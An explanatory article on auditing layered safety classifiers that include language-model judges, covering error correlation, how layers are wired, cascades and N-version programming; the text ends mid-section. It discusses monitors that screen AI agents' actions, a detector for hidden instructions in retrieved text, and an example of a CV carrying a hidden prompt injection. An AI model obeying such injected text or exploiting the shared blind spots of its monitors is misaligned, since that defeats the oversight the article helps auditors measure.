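# Auditing layered classifiers in which one layer is a language model

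## What a layered classifier is and how it can be wrong

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into classes. A spam filter, for example, sorts incoming messages into "deliver" and "hold". Many safety systems are also classifiers, because they only have to decide whether to stop something or let it pass. Hospital software does this with medication orders. Companies that run AI agents (language models that act through software tools) do it with each action an agent proposes, because a single bad command can delete a database.

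A layered classifier reaches its decision through several checks, called layers, each of which returns a verdict or a score. A rule layer applies fixed, handwritten conditions, such as "flag any order above the maximum daily dose", and always gives the same verdict on the same case. A model layer sends the case as text, with instructions, to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and uses the model's verdict. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied a typical combination for screening the actions of AI agents, made up of one rule layer of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges.

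When a layer returns a score, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the layer stops a case. If a model layer rates the danger of an order from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.9 will stop fewer orders than one of 0.5. Doctors will see fewer pointless warnings, but more dangerous orders will get through. No threshold prevents both kinds of error unless the scores perfectly separate dangerous orders from safe ones.

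A miss is a case the system should stop but does not, such as a tenfold overdose that reaches the ward. A false alarm is a case the system should pass but stops, such as a high but correct dose for a very heavy patient. An auditor can count misses and false alarms for a single layer or for the whole system.

Neither count means anything without a ground truth, the answer that evaluators treat as correct for each case, which someone usually has to produce by hand. In *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System*, Jeong, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested software that checks prescriptions for blood-thinning drugs. At least two pharmacists independently reviewed every prescription to establish the right answer. People do not always agree on the right answer. For one of the test sets that Yang used, a human annotator relabelled all 224 cases without seeing the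 existing labels and disagreed on 31 of them, which the set's makers then removed. Removing them leaves cleaner labels, but it also excludes cases that people find hard to judge, and a classifier may well struggle with those too.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) defines an audit as someone other than a system's maker measuring the system's output against a standard of what it ought to do. For example, an outside pharmacist might check how many known overdoses a hospital's software stops.

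### Ways of wiring the layers

The same layers can make a strict system or a lax one, depending on how designers connect them.

In veto wiring, every layer checks the case and any one of them can stop it. The blood-thinner software comes close to this. It has 44 rules about the patient, 1,129 rules about drug interactions, and a conventional machine-learning model (not a language model) that estimates the probability that a pharmacist will need to step in. The rules and the model assess every prescription separately. If a rule fires, the software sets the risk to 1. Otherwise, it uses the model's estimate. The model can therefore add alerts but never cancel one. A veto system misses a dangerous case only if every layer misses it, but users receive every layer's false alarms.

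In escalation wiring, a first layer decides which cases a second layer sees, and only the second can stop them. This is usually done to reduce computing costs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes small, fast classifiers that pick out content in sensitive domains such as biology for a slower reasoning model to review. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* points out that the first layer can tolerate many false alarms, because a flag only leads to a second look. Its misses must be rare, since the second layer never receives the cases that the first lets through.

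Override wiring lets a later layer, often a person, release what an earlier one stopped. In the system that *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* describes, the ordering software shows the physician each alert from its rules, and the physician can cancel the order or override the alert. Physicians often override alerts. Jeong and colleagues cite an override rate of 73% for alerts from South Korea's national drug-checking system in large hospitals, largely because of alert fatigue, and rates of 62% to 95% in other countries. A language model could do the same job, for instance by dismissing a dose alert when the patient's notes explain the dose.

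Override and escalation give the same result when both layers work, because in both designs a case stays stopped only if both layers object to it. They differ when the second layer times out or returns unreadable output. Under override, the first layer's stop remains in place, but under escalation nothing has stopped the case yet, so it passes unless the designers have planned for the failure.

In the last pattern, a weighted sum, each layer contributes points to a total, and the system stops the case if the total crosses a threshold. The mail server Stalwart works this way, and its *LLM classifier* documentation gives the default weights. A message's spam score rises by 3.0 points if the language model is highly confident that the message is unsolicited, and falls by 3.0 if the model is highly confident that it is legitimate. Suppose the threshold were 5 and the other tests had given a message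 6 points. A highly confident "legitimate" from the model would lower the total to 3 and the server would deliver the message, so a weighted sum can let one layer override the others without an explicit rule for doing so.

Real systems mix these patterns. The spam filter Rspamd escalates a message to its language model only if the message isn't already obviously spam or obviously fine, and then treats the model as one classifier among several. An administrator can also have it query several models at once. By default, it counts the message as spam if most of them give a spam probability above 0.75 and as wanted mail if most give one below 0.25. Otherwise it adds no verdict from the models and marks the message as uncertain.

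Other systems hand doubtful cases to a person by returning a "review" verdict. A layer's miss rate then depends on whether "review" counts as a catch. One of the judges in Yang's study returned "review" on 47 of the 560 actions that deserved a block. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if review counts as a catch, which is the best result of any layer, and 9.8% if review counts as a failure to stop the action, which is an ordinary result. The choice of counting rule reversed five of the study's conclusions, each time in favor of the judge that deferred most. Which rule is right depends on whether a person is there to take the case and what that person does with it.

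### What is unusual about a language model as a layer

A language model can be a layer in any of these arrangements as easily as a rule can, but an auditor can assume much less about the model.

In a language model layer, a prompt takes the place of a specification. An auditor can read the rule "no more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day" and test it at 3.9 and 4.1 grams. A traditional trained classifier contains no such rule. Developers label thousands of examples according to a policy, and training fits a boundary to the examples, so the classifier never receives the policy itself. With a language model, the developer writes the policy into the prompt, and the model applies it when a case arrives. OpenAI released its gpt-oss-safeguard models for this use. A new policy needs no retraining, but OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

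But the wording of a prompt matters as well as its meaning. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave language models a safety policy and records of what AI agents had done, and asked whether each agent had behaved safely. Then they reworded the policy. Three annotators certified that each rewording kept the meaning, and the researchers reran the original prompt to measure how often verdicts flipped without any rewording. Across four small models, rewording flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that baseline. In three of the four, the most damaging change was moving the exceptions to the front of the policy. The models also responded to meaning, since switching from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction. A much larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no excess flips from rewording, so the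 problem may shrink with better models. It still changed its verdict occasionally, and 31% of those changes were on clear-cut cases under a policy whose meaning had stayed the same.

A model layer also reads text that other people wrote, and that text can steer it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. If a candidate hides a sentence telling the model to approve the CV, the model may comply, because current language models don't enforce a boundary between their instructions and the text they examine. A dose limit can't be steered this way, because it only compares two numbers.

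Text can distort a measurement even when it isn't hostile. On a test set of mostly cloud and other computer infrastructure commands, Yang found that a DeepSeek judge failed to stop seven of 87 dangerous actions when it saw only the action. It stopped all 87 when it also saw a short human-written description, because the descriptions gave away much of the answer. An audit that included the descriptions would have overstated how well the layer stops dangerous actions.

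A model layer's verdict on the same input can also vary between runs. Language models usually pick each word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports how often two small OpenAI models changed their verdict when they judged the same question repeatedly. At temperature 1 the rates were 13.3% and 13.9%. At temperature 0, which should remove chance, they fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. These models are old and the exact figures will not carry over to newer ones, but the remaining variation has a general cause. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the services through which people use these models are not deterministic even at temperature 0. Some operators also choose a higher temperature (Stalwart's default is 0.5). A model layer may therefore miss an order once and stop the identical order the next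 time, so its miss rate is an average over runs as well as over cases.

Finally, the provider can change the model. When a software library changes, it normally gets a new version number, and its users decide when to adopt it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers of language models update the model, its safety policies and the machinery that runs it without changing the address. Facchini calls it version drift when the provider keeps the same model under the name but delivers it differently, for instance with new safety filters, and product drift when the provider replaces or retires the model behind the name. Facchini audited four models in September 2025 for bias in investment decisions and checked them again a year later. The providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route used for the audit. The fourth was still available under its name,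 but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes.

The model can also change in the middle of a test. Yang requested one version of a model for 112 batches of cases, and a different version answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only trace was a log field naming the version that answered. The switch affected 79% of the dangerous cases in one test set and 32% in another, so a comparison between the two sets would partly have been a comparison between two models. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that without such a log, the model named in an organisation's compliance documents may not be the one its users get. A hospital that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines avoids this problem but still has the ones about wording and other people's text.

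### An invented hospital

In this invented example, hospital software checks 1,000,000 medication orders, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A rule layer compares each order with dose limits and a table of drug interactions. A model layer reads the patient's notes. Each layer misses 100 of the dangerous orders. The rule layer raises a false alarm on 1% of the 999,000 safe orders, and the model layer on 2%.

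| | Rule layer | Model layer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders it stops | 900 | 900 |
| Dangerous orders it misses | 100 | 100 |
| Safe orders it stops | 9,990 | 19,980 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 4.3% |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that the system should stop, here 0.1%. Precision is the share of stopped cases that should have been stopped. The rule layer stops 10,890 orders, of which 900 are dangerous, so its precision is 8.3%. Its precision is low, even though it catches nine dangerous orders in ten, because dangerous orders are so rare. If one order in ten were dangerous, the same error rates would give a precision of 91%.

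In real hospitals, Jeong and colleagues found errors in 1.1% of the 75,200 blood-thinner prescriptions used to develop their system and in 8.5% of those they reviewed at a second hospital, so precision at one site is a poor guide to precision at another. Their software also raised alerts on roughly a fifth to a third of prescriptions, far more than the layers in the invented example do. The invented example probably also overstates how well the model layer performs. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested language models on 91 prescribing errors, and even the best arrangement, a pharmacist working with a model, had a recall (the share of errors found) of only 0.61.

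The table does not show how the two layers' misses relate. Two layers are independent if knowing that one missed a case does not change the probability that the other missed it. For example, if the rule layer misses an order because a clerk mistyped one line of the interaction table, that error does not make the model layer any more or less likely to misread the patient's notes. The comparison has to include only dangerous orders, because across all orders any two competent layers will mostly agree by passing the safe ones and stopping the dangerous ones.

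Conditional independence is independence within a group of cases that share a feature. Suppose both layers do worse on children's doses than on adults'. Within either group, a miss by one layer may not change the chance that the other missed the same order. But when the groups are combined, a miss by the rule layer makes it more likely that the patient is a child, and therefore more likely that the model layer missed the order too.

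Yang writes that people who stack checks on AI agents generally assume the layers' error rates can be multiplied, which means assuming the errors are independent. The hospital's managers might well assume this too. They know that each layer misses 100 dangerous orders, but they don't know whether these are the same 100, so they can't tell how many get past both layers.

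## How the errors of the layers add up to the error of the system

The hospital's managers need one more number. Under veto wiring, a dangerous order gets through only if both layers miss it. The share that gets through, called the joint miss rate, is

joint miss rate = p₁ × P(layer 2 misses | layer 1 missed)

where p₁ is the miss rate of the first layer and the vertical bar means "given that". The rule layer missed 100 of the 1,000 dangerous orders, so p₁ is 0.1. Suppose pharmacists went through those 100 orders and found that the model layer had missed 46 of them. The second factor would be 0.46 and the joint miss rate 0.046, or 46 orders.

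This formula holds whether or not the layers' errors are independent. Replacing the second factor with p₂, the model layer's miss rate over all dangerous orders (also 0.1), assumes independence. It gives the product rule, p₁ × p₂, which predicts that only 10 orders get through. The product rule is right only if the orders that the rule layer missed are no harder for the model layer than other dangerous orders. That is often false, since some cases are hard for every kind of check.

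### The error correlation

The error correlation φ (phi) measures how far the layers depart from the product rule. Each layer has a column of 1,000 digits, with a 1 for each dangerous order it missed and a 0 for each one it stopped. The ordinary correlation between the two columns is φ, which is 0 if the layers are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same orders.

The joint miss rate follows from the definition of a correlation. Multiply the two columns row by row. The result is 1 only where both layers missed the order, so the average of these products is the joint miss rate. The covariance of the columns is that average minus the product of the columns' own averages, which makes it the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. A correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations, and a column of 1s and 0s with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives

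joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ · √(p₁(1−p₁) · p₂(1−p₂))

For the hospital, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ. If φ is 0, the rate is 0.01, as the product rule predicts. If φ is 0.4, the rate is 0.046, so 46 dangerous orders get through instead of 10. Even if φ is only 0.11, about twice as many get through as the product rule predicts.

Correlation matters more when the layers are good. If each layer missed 1% of dangerous orders, the product rule would give one joint miss in 10,000. At φ = 0.4 the true rate would be about 41 in 10,000, or 41 times as high. The same correlation raised the hospital's joint misses by a factor of 4.6.

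Even if the managers don't know φ, they can put limits on the joint miss rate. The number of orders that both layers miss can't exceed the number that either layer misses, so the rate is at most min(p₁, p₂). If the two layers' misses add up to more than the total number of dangerous orders, some misses must overlap, so the rate is at least max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1). These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. In the hospital they allow anything from 0 to 100 joint misses. Zero joint misses would require a φ of about −0.11. With 100 joint misses, the model layer catches nothing that the rule layer missed, so it adds no safety.

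The upper bound also limits φ, so φ can make a correlation look weaker than it is. If the model layer had missed only 20 dangerous orders, the layers could have shared at most 20 misses, and φ could not have exceeded 0.43. A φ of 0.4 would then have meant that the rule layer also missed about 19 of those 20 orders, even though 0.4 sounds moderate. An auditor who reports φ should also report the number of joint misses.

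### False alarms, and the same layers under escalation

Under veto wiring, either layer can stop a safe order on its own. The system's false alarms therefore equal the two layers' false alarms added together, minus the safe orders that both layers stop, since the sum counts those twice. The rule layer stops 9,990 safe orders and the model layer stops 19,980. If their false alarms are independent, both layers stop 1% × 2% of the 999,000 safe orders, or about 200, and the system raises about 29,770 false alarms.

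The formula with φ also works for false alarms, but an auditor has to compute a separate φ over the safe orders, because two layers can miss the same dangerous orders and still raise false alarms on quite different safe ones. If this φ were also 0.4, the layers would share 5,766 false alarms and the total would fall to 24,204. So under veto wiring, correlation spares the doctors about 5,600 false alarms but lets 36 more dangerous orders through.

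Now suppose the managers switch to escalation wiring, with the rule layer first. The system then misses an order whenever either layer misses it. Each layer misses 100 orders, so the system misses 200 minus the number that both miss. That total is 190 under independence and 154 at φ = 0.4. The system raises a false alarm only when both layers object to a safe order, which happens about 200 times under independence and 5,766 times at φ = 0.4. The same numbers hold for override wiring, as long as both layers work.

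| | Independent | φ = 0.4 | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto: dangerous orders missed | 10 | 46 | 0 to 100 |
| Veto: safe orders stopped | 29,770 | 24,204 | 19,980 to 29,970 |
| Escalation: dangerous orders missed | 190 | 154 | 100 to 200 |
| Escalation: safe orders stopped | 200 | 5,766 | 0 to 9,990 |

Correlation between the layers' errors makes a system error more common if every layer has to fail to cause it, and rarer if one failure is enough. It therefore makes misses more common under veto wiring and false alarms more common under escalation wiring.

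The harm from correlation is also proportionally much larger than the benefit. Under escalation, correlation multiplies the false alarms by 29 but cuts the misses by less than a fifth. The product of two small error rates is tiny, so even a modest overlap between the layers' errors is large by comparison. A team that assumes independence will slightly overestimate one kind of error and may greatly underestimate the other.

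With the same layers and thresholds, veto wiring never misses more orders than escalation wiring, however correlated the layers' errors are, because veto wiring misses an order only when both layers miss it, while escalation wiring misses it when either layer does. In practice the thresholds usually differ. Designers who use escalation tend to let the first layer flag many orders, which lowers its miss rate and therefore the system's.

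### A cascade in which multiplying is exact

Some designers multiply the rates of their layers and get exactly the right answer. The classic example is the face detector in Viola and Jones (2001). *Robust Real-time Object Detection* builds it from a long series of classifiers, called a cascade. The detector looks at an image through small windows at many positions and sizes. It drops a window if any classifier rejects it, and reports a face only where every classifier accepts the window. This is escalation wiring with many layers, designed to catch faces.

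Almost no windows contain a face, so the early classifiers can be crude as long as they keep the faces. The first one uses only two features of the image and takes about 60 processor instructions. On the validation images it kept every face and wrongly accepted 40% of the other windows.

Viola and Jones calculate a cascade's detection rate by multiplying the detection rates of its stages, and they calculate its false positive rate the same way. If ten stages each keep 99% of the faces, the cascade finds 0.99¹⁰ of them, or about 90%. Each stage can accept even 30% of the non-faces, because the cascade then accepts only 0.3¹⁰ of them, or about six in a million.

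These calculations don't require the stages' errors to be independent, even though they look like the product rule. Viola and Jones define each stage's rate over "the examples that get through to it", so the second stage's rate is the probability that it accepts a window the first stage accepted, and the third stage's rate is conditional on both earlier stages. Multiplying these conditional probabilities extends the formula from the start of the section to more factors and gives the exact joint rate, however strongly the stages' errors correlate.

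The correlation still shows up in the rates of the later stages. Windows that the first stage wrongly passes are harder to classify than typical ones, and Viola and Jones point out that deeper stages have higher false positive rates at the same detection rate. To account for this in training, after they finish each stage they run the cascade built so far on images without faces and use its false detections as the non-face examples for the next stage.

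Viola and Jones's *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* describes a version of the full detector with 38 stages that finds over 90% of faces with a false positive rate of one in a million. On geometric average, each stage must accept about 70% of the non-faces that reach it, compared with 30% in the ten-stage example.

Suppose instead that someone measured each of the ten stages on all windows. If every stage wrongly accepts 30% of all non-faces, the cascade could accept anywhere from none of them to 30%. It would accept 30% if all ten stages made the same mistakes, which is about 50,000 times the product of their rates. The detection rate can vary much less. If every stage keeps 99% of all faces, the cascade finds between 90% and 99% of them, and the product is close to the bottom of that range.

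The hospital could make this mistake with just two layers. The supplier of the model layer might test it on all safe orders and correctly report a false alarm rate of 2%. Under escalation, the model layer receives only the orders that the rule layer flags. At φ = 0.4 it stops 5,766 of the 9,990 safe orders it receives, a false alarm rate of 58%. Multiplying the rule layer's 1% by 58% gives the right total, while using 2% instead gives a total 29 times too small. The model layer's detection rate improves under escalation, from 90% of all dangerous orders to 94% of those it receives, because the rule layer has already let through some of the orders that the model layer would have missed.

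An auditor can avoid the error by measuring each layer on the cases that the earlier layers send it. But those measurements no longer hold once someone changes the first layer's threshold, because the second layer then receives a different mix of cases. Running every layer on every test case and keeping all the verdicts is more flexible, because the auditor can then count the errors of any arrangement of the layers directly.

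### Three or more layers

The exact formula extends to any number of layers. Under veto wiring with three layers, the joint miss rate is p₁ times the probability that the second layer misses given that the first did, times the probability that the third misses given that both others did. The Fréchet bounds also extend to k layers. The upper bound is the lowest miss rate of any single layer, and the lower bound is the sum of the miss rates minus (k − 1), or zero if that is negative.

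Correlations between pairs of layers, however, don't determine the joint rate. Suppose the hospital adds a third layer that also misses 100 dangerous orders, and each pair of layers shares 46 misses, so that φ is 0.4 for every pair. The same 46 orders could get past all three layers. Or each pair could share a different set of orders: 46 that only the first and second layers miss, 46 that only the first and third miss, and 46 that only the second and third miss. Each layer would then have 92 shared misses and 8 of its own, and no order would get past all three. The miss rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both cases.

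Even if every pair of layers has a correlation of zero, the system's error rate can vary. Each pair then shares 10 misses among the 1,000 orders. If the three layers were fully independent, all three would miss one order, since 0.1³ is 0.001. But every pair could share the same 10 misses, and then 10 orders would get through.

Miss rates and pairwise correlations are not enough to calculate the joint miss rate, which is how often every layer misses the same dangerous action. Yang's stack of one rule layer and four judges can produce 32 patterns of catches and misses, and describing how often each occurs takes 31 numbers. Five miss rates and ten pairwise correlations supply only 15. These figures do give an upper limit, because the joint miss rate can't exceed the rate at which any two layers both miss. To find the actual joint miss rate, an auditor has to count the cases that every layer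 missed.

### An exponential bound for voting detectors

Designers of larger systems sometimes assume independence to get an error bound without that count. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption for AEGIS, a system that looks for hidden instructions in text that a language model retrieves, such as a web page. AEGIS has several small detectors that each read the language model's internal activity at a different depth. In one of its two modes, each detector votes, and AEGIS flags the text if the votes reach a quorum.

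Chen and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flags at most a share β of harmless texts. They then assume that the detectors' errors are independent and apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to stray above its expected value. For L detectors and a quorum of Γ votes, they obtain

false alarm rate ≤ exp(−2L(Γ/L − β)²)

In their example, β is 0.1 and the quorum is half the detectors, which gives a bound of 4.1% for 10 detectors, 0.17% for 20, and about one in nine million for 50. They conclude that designers can set looser thresholds on the individual detectors to catch more attacks, and rely on the vote to keep false alarms down.

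If the detectors' errors are not independent, adding detectors may not lower the maximum false alarm rate that can be guaranteed. Suppose 10 detectors each wrongly flag 100 of 1,000 harmless texts, and the system raises an alarm when at least half of them flag a text. The detectors produce 1,000 wrong flags in total and each false alarm requires five, so there can be at most 200 false alarms, a rate of 20%. With 20 detectors there are 2,000 wrong flags and each false alarm requires ten, so the maximum is still 200. The guaranteed maximum therefore stays at 20% however many detectors are added, which is twice the false alarm rate of a single detector.

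The paper is inconsistent about how serious this is. Its appendix describes independence as suitable for a worst-case analysis, but its limitations section says the assumption may not hold and calls the bound "optimistic". The limitations section is right, because independence is far from the worst case and detectors that read the same text inside the same network are likely to make the same mistakes.

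The experiments don't test the bound, because AEGIS normally adds up the detectors' scores instead of counting votes. With scores added up, going from three detectors to seven raised the false alarm rate in four of the six configurations that Chen and colleagues tried on two Llama models. AEGIS still performed well overall. On the main test model, it missed at most 0.2% of each type of attack, with a false alarm rate of 2.9% according to the results table (the text gives 0.29%). These measurements are better evidence for AEGIS than the bound is, because they come from running the whole system and require no assumption about how the detectors' errors are related.

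### Chained judges

The same assumption does much less damage in a model of chained judges. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies that used language models to evaluate health-care text or the output of medical AI. None of the studies had calculated how errors build up when several judges work together, so the reviewers proposed formulas for it. If k judges work in sequence, each makes an error with probability p, and the errors are independent, then the probability of at least one error is

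1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

One example is a chain of three judges that check a hospital discharge summary for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. If each judge is wrong 15% of the time and their errors are independent, about 39% of summaries will receive at least one wrong judgment.

One failure is enough to spoil the result here, as with misses under escalation, so correlation should lower the figure. Li and colleagues write that correlation increases it, but their own formula for correlated judges has the opposite effect. It multiplies (1 − p)ᵏ, the probability that no judge errs, by

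1 + r · (k(k − 1)/2) · p/(1 − p)

where r is the correlation between each pair of judges. With the value they use, r = 0.6, the probability of at least one error falls from 39% to 19%.

For two judges, this formula gives the same result as the escalation arithmetic above. For three, it computes a joint rate from pairwise correlations, and the result is impossible. In 1,000 summaries each judge makes 150 errors, and a correlation of 0.6 means that each pair shares 99 of them. With only 150 errors each, all three judges must then have at least 48 in common. The number of summaries with at least one error must therefore be between 201 and 252, but the formula gives 191.

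The value of r is doubtful too. Li and colleagues take it from a finding that when two language models are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. But φ depends on how often both models are wrong on the same question, which that finding doesn't measure.

The original 39% is still a useful estimate if the judges' errors are not independent. In the worst case, the three judges never err on the same summary, and at least one of them errs on 45% of summaries. In the best case, they always err together, and the figure is 15%. The 39% is close to the upper limit, and if the judges' errors are positively correlated, it will usually be too high.

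The correlated formula could cause trouble in practice because institutions following MedJUDGE, the framework that Li and colleagues propose, would use these formulas to decide whether a system is acceptable. For moderate-risk uses, the error rate of the whole system must be below 10%. Three independent judges that are each wrong 5% of the time give a system error rate of 14%, so the system fails. If the hospital reports a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 6% and the same system passes. But hospitals following MedJUDGE are also supposed to choose judges from different model families to reduce correlation, which would raise the calculated error in a chain like this.

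Diversity makes more sense for a majority vote, which Li and colleagues also model. If three independent judges are each wrong 15% of the time, their majority is wrong 6.1% of the time (the paper prints 5.7%). For correlated judges, the paper interpolates linearly between the independent figure and 15%, because three perfectly correlated judges are no better than one. At r = 0.6, this gives an error rate of 11.4%.

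But a vote can do worse than it does under perfect correlation. The three judges make 450 errors between them in 1,000 summaries, and a wrong majority needs only two. If all three are never wrong on the same summary, those errors can produce 225 wrong verdicts, a rate of 22.5%, and the hospital would do better with a single judge. Each pair of judges would share 75 errors, which corresponds to a φ of only 0.41.

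## Why layers built separately still fail on the same cases

Two layers can make the same mistakes even if the teams that built them had no contact. Engineers encountered this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write programs to the same requirements. The programs run on the same input, and the system uses the output that most of them give. Supporters expected this method to be extremely reliable because they assumed that programs written separately would fail independently.

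### Why separate work doesn't make errors independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave a mathematical reason to doubt this. They wrote about programs, but their model works equally well for layers. Imagine all the layers of one kind that competent teams might have built. The difficulty of a case x, written θ(x), is the share of those possible layers that would miss it. Two teams working separately amount to two random draws from that collection, so the probability that both of their layers miss x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the dangerous cases gives

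joint miss rate = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E means the average over cases and Var is the variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs between cases. E[θ] is the miss rate of a typical layer, so E[θ]² is what the product rule predicts. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. For layers of the same kind, the product rule is therefore too optimistic on average, even if the teams share nothing.

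Suppose that 200 of the hospital's 1,000 dangerous orders are hard, and that each layer misses a hard order half the time and never misses the other 800. Each layer then misses 100 orders, or 10%. Both layers miss a quarter of the hard orders, so there are 50 joint misses, or 5%, while the product rule predicts 10. Any order that one layer misses must be hard, so the chance that the other layer also misses it is 50% instead of 10%. The variance of the miss probability across orders is 0.04, and φ is 0.04/0.09, or 0.44.

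A third layer of the same kind would halve the joint misses to 25, and ten layers would leave almost none. Suppose instead that 47 orders get past every possible layer, and that each other order has a 5.6% chance of getting past any given one. Each layer would still miss about 100 orders, and each pair would still share about 50. But the joint misses would fall only to 47 with a third layer, and would still be 47 with ten. An auditor can't distinguish these two situations using figures for pairs of layers.

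The same analysis applies when a hospital runs one language model twice on each order. If the model's answers vary from run to run, θ(x) is the share of runs that miss order x, and a second run helps only with orders that the model sometimes catches. For a rule layer, θ is 0 or 1 for every order, so a second run never changes the result.

### Why different methods might do better

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

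joint miss rate = E[θ_A · θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be zero or negative. If it is negative, the layers share fewer misses than independent layers would.

Suppose 200 dangerous orders are hard for rule layers and 200 are hard for model layers, and each layer misses half of its own hard orders. The joint misses will be a quarter of the orders that are hard for both. If the two groups are identical, there are 50 joint misses, as before. If they overlap in 40 orders, as they would by chance, there are 10. If they don't overlap, there are none.

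In theory, pairing a rule layer with a model layer helps because they miss different errors. A rule layer can't detect an allergy that a nurse mentioned only in the notes, while a model layer may process the notes correctly but miss a misplaced decimal point. Some orders may still be hard for both, such as one for a very new drug, because the hospital's interaction table might have no entry for it and the language model might have been trained on little text about it.

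A mixed pair never does worse than the average of the two unmixed pairs, because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be negative and so E[θ_A · θ_B] is at most the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. But diversity doesn't make up for a layer that is worse on the same cases, so a mixed pair can still do worse than the better unmixed pair. Suppose the same 200 orders are hard for both kinds of layer, but model layers miss 90% of them and rule layers only 50%. Two rule layers would both miss 50 of the orders, a mixed pair 90, and two model layers 162.

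### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986. By then, Airbus was using two separately written programs in the A310's flap controls, and other engineers had proposed the method for nuclear reactors.

Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs from one set of requirements. The task was a small anti-missile problem from an aerospace company, in which the program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and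 compared each program's 241 results per input with those of an older, heavily tested program, counting any difference as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. To test independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate the probability that two or more would fail on the same input, by subtracting from 1 the probability that none would fail and the probability that exactly one would. If the programs were independent, two or more should have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, but they did so on 1,255. That is about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

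The overlap could be extreme even between programs from different universities. A Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and an Irvine program failed on all of those and on 936 in total. The product rule predicts less than one joint failure for this pair. Their φ is only 0.59, but that is the highest value their failure rates allow.

The shared failures came from ordinary human mistakes. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student remembered only one of the two. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the task were hardest, they gave similar answers, as the Eckhardt–Lee model would suggest.

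Programs that share a mistake don't always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when the computer rounds numbers. The mistake made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but two or more failed on the same input only eight times.

The experiment drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and from his former students. The researchers quote and answer the objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

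The critics also questioned the programs' quality, calling the programming process casual and the 200-case acceptance test too small. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also done their own testing, and that the programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average. In one of the UCLA experiments the average was 27%, although that experiment may have used deliberately difficult inputs.

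The critics also argued that a six-page specification left little room for diversity, since the one in UCLA's latest study was 64 pages long. Knight and Leveson replied that theirs was short because they had removed all advice on how to solve the problem. They said UCLA's specification prescribed the algorithms, which made the programs more alike.

Finally, the critics pointed out that the UCLA study had found very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count. Some of their own programs had failed together because of faults that looked unrelated, and they could find no sign that UCLA had tested whether failures were independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes the strongest evidence in their reply, a later NASA-led experiment. Four universities wrote 20 programs using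 a process close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part. The results again contradicted the assumption that failures are independent.

N-version programming reduced failures considerably in the Knight–Leveson experiment, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million on average, compared with 700 for a single program. Multiplying the individual failure rates, which assumes independence, would have predicted about one in a million. The programs were short and all solved the same problem, so the size of the gap between the predicted and observed rates may not carry over to other software.

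Independence may also be impossible to check where it matters most. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, because testers would have to run far too many cases.

### Agreement between language models

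Language models from different companies might seem like modern N-version programs, and several large studies have compared their mistakes. But most of these studies used multiple-choice questions, and their headline figures are easy to misread.

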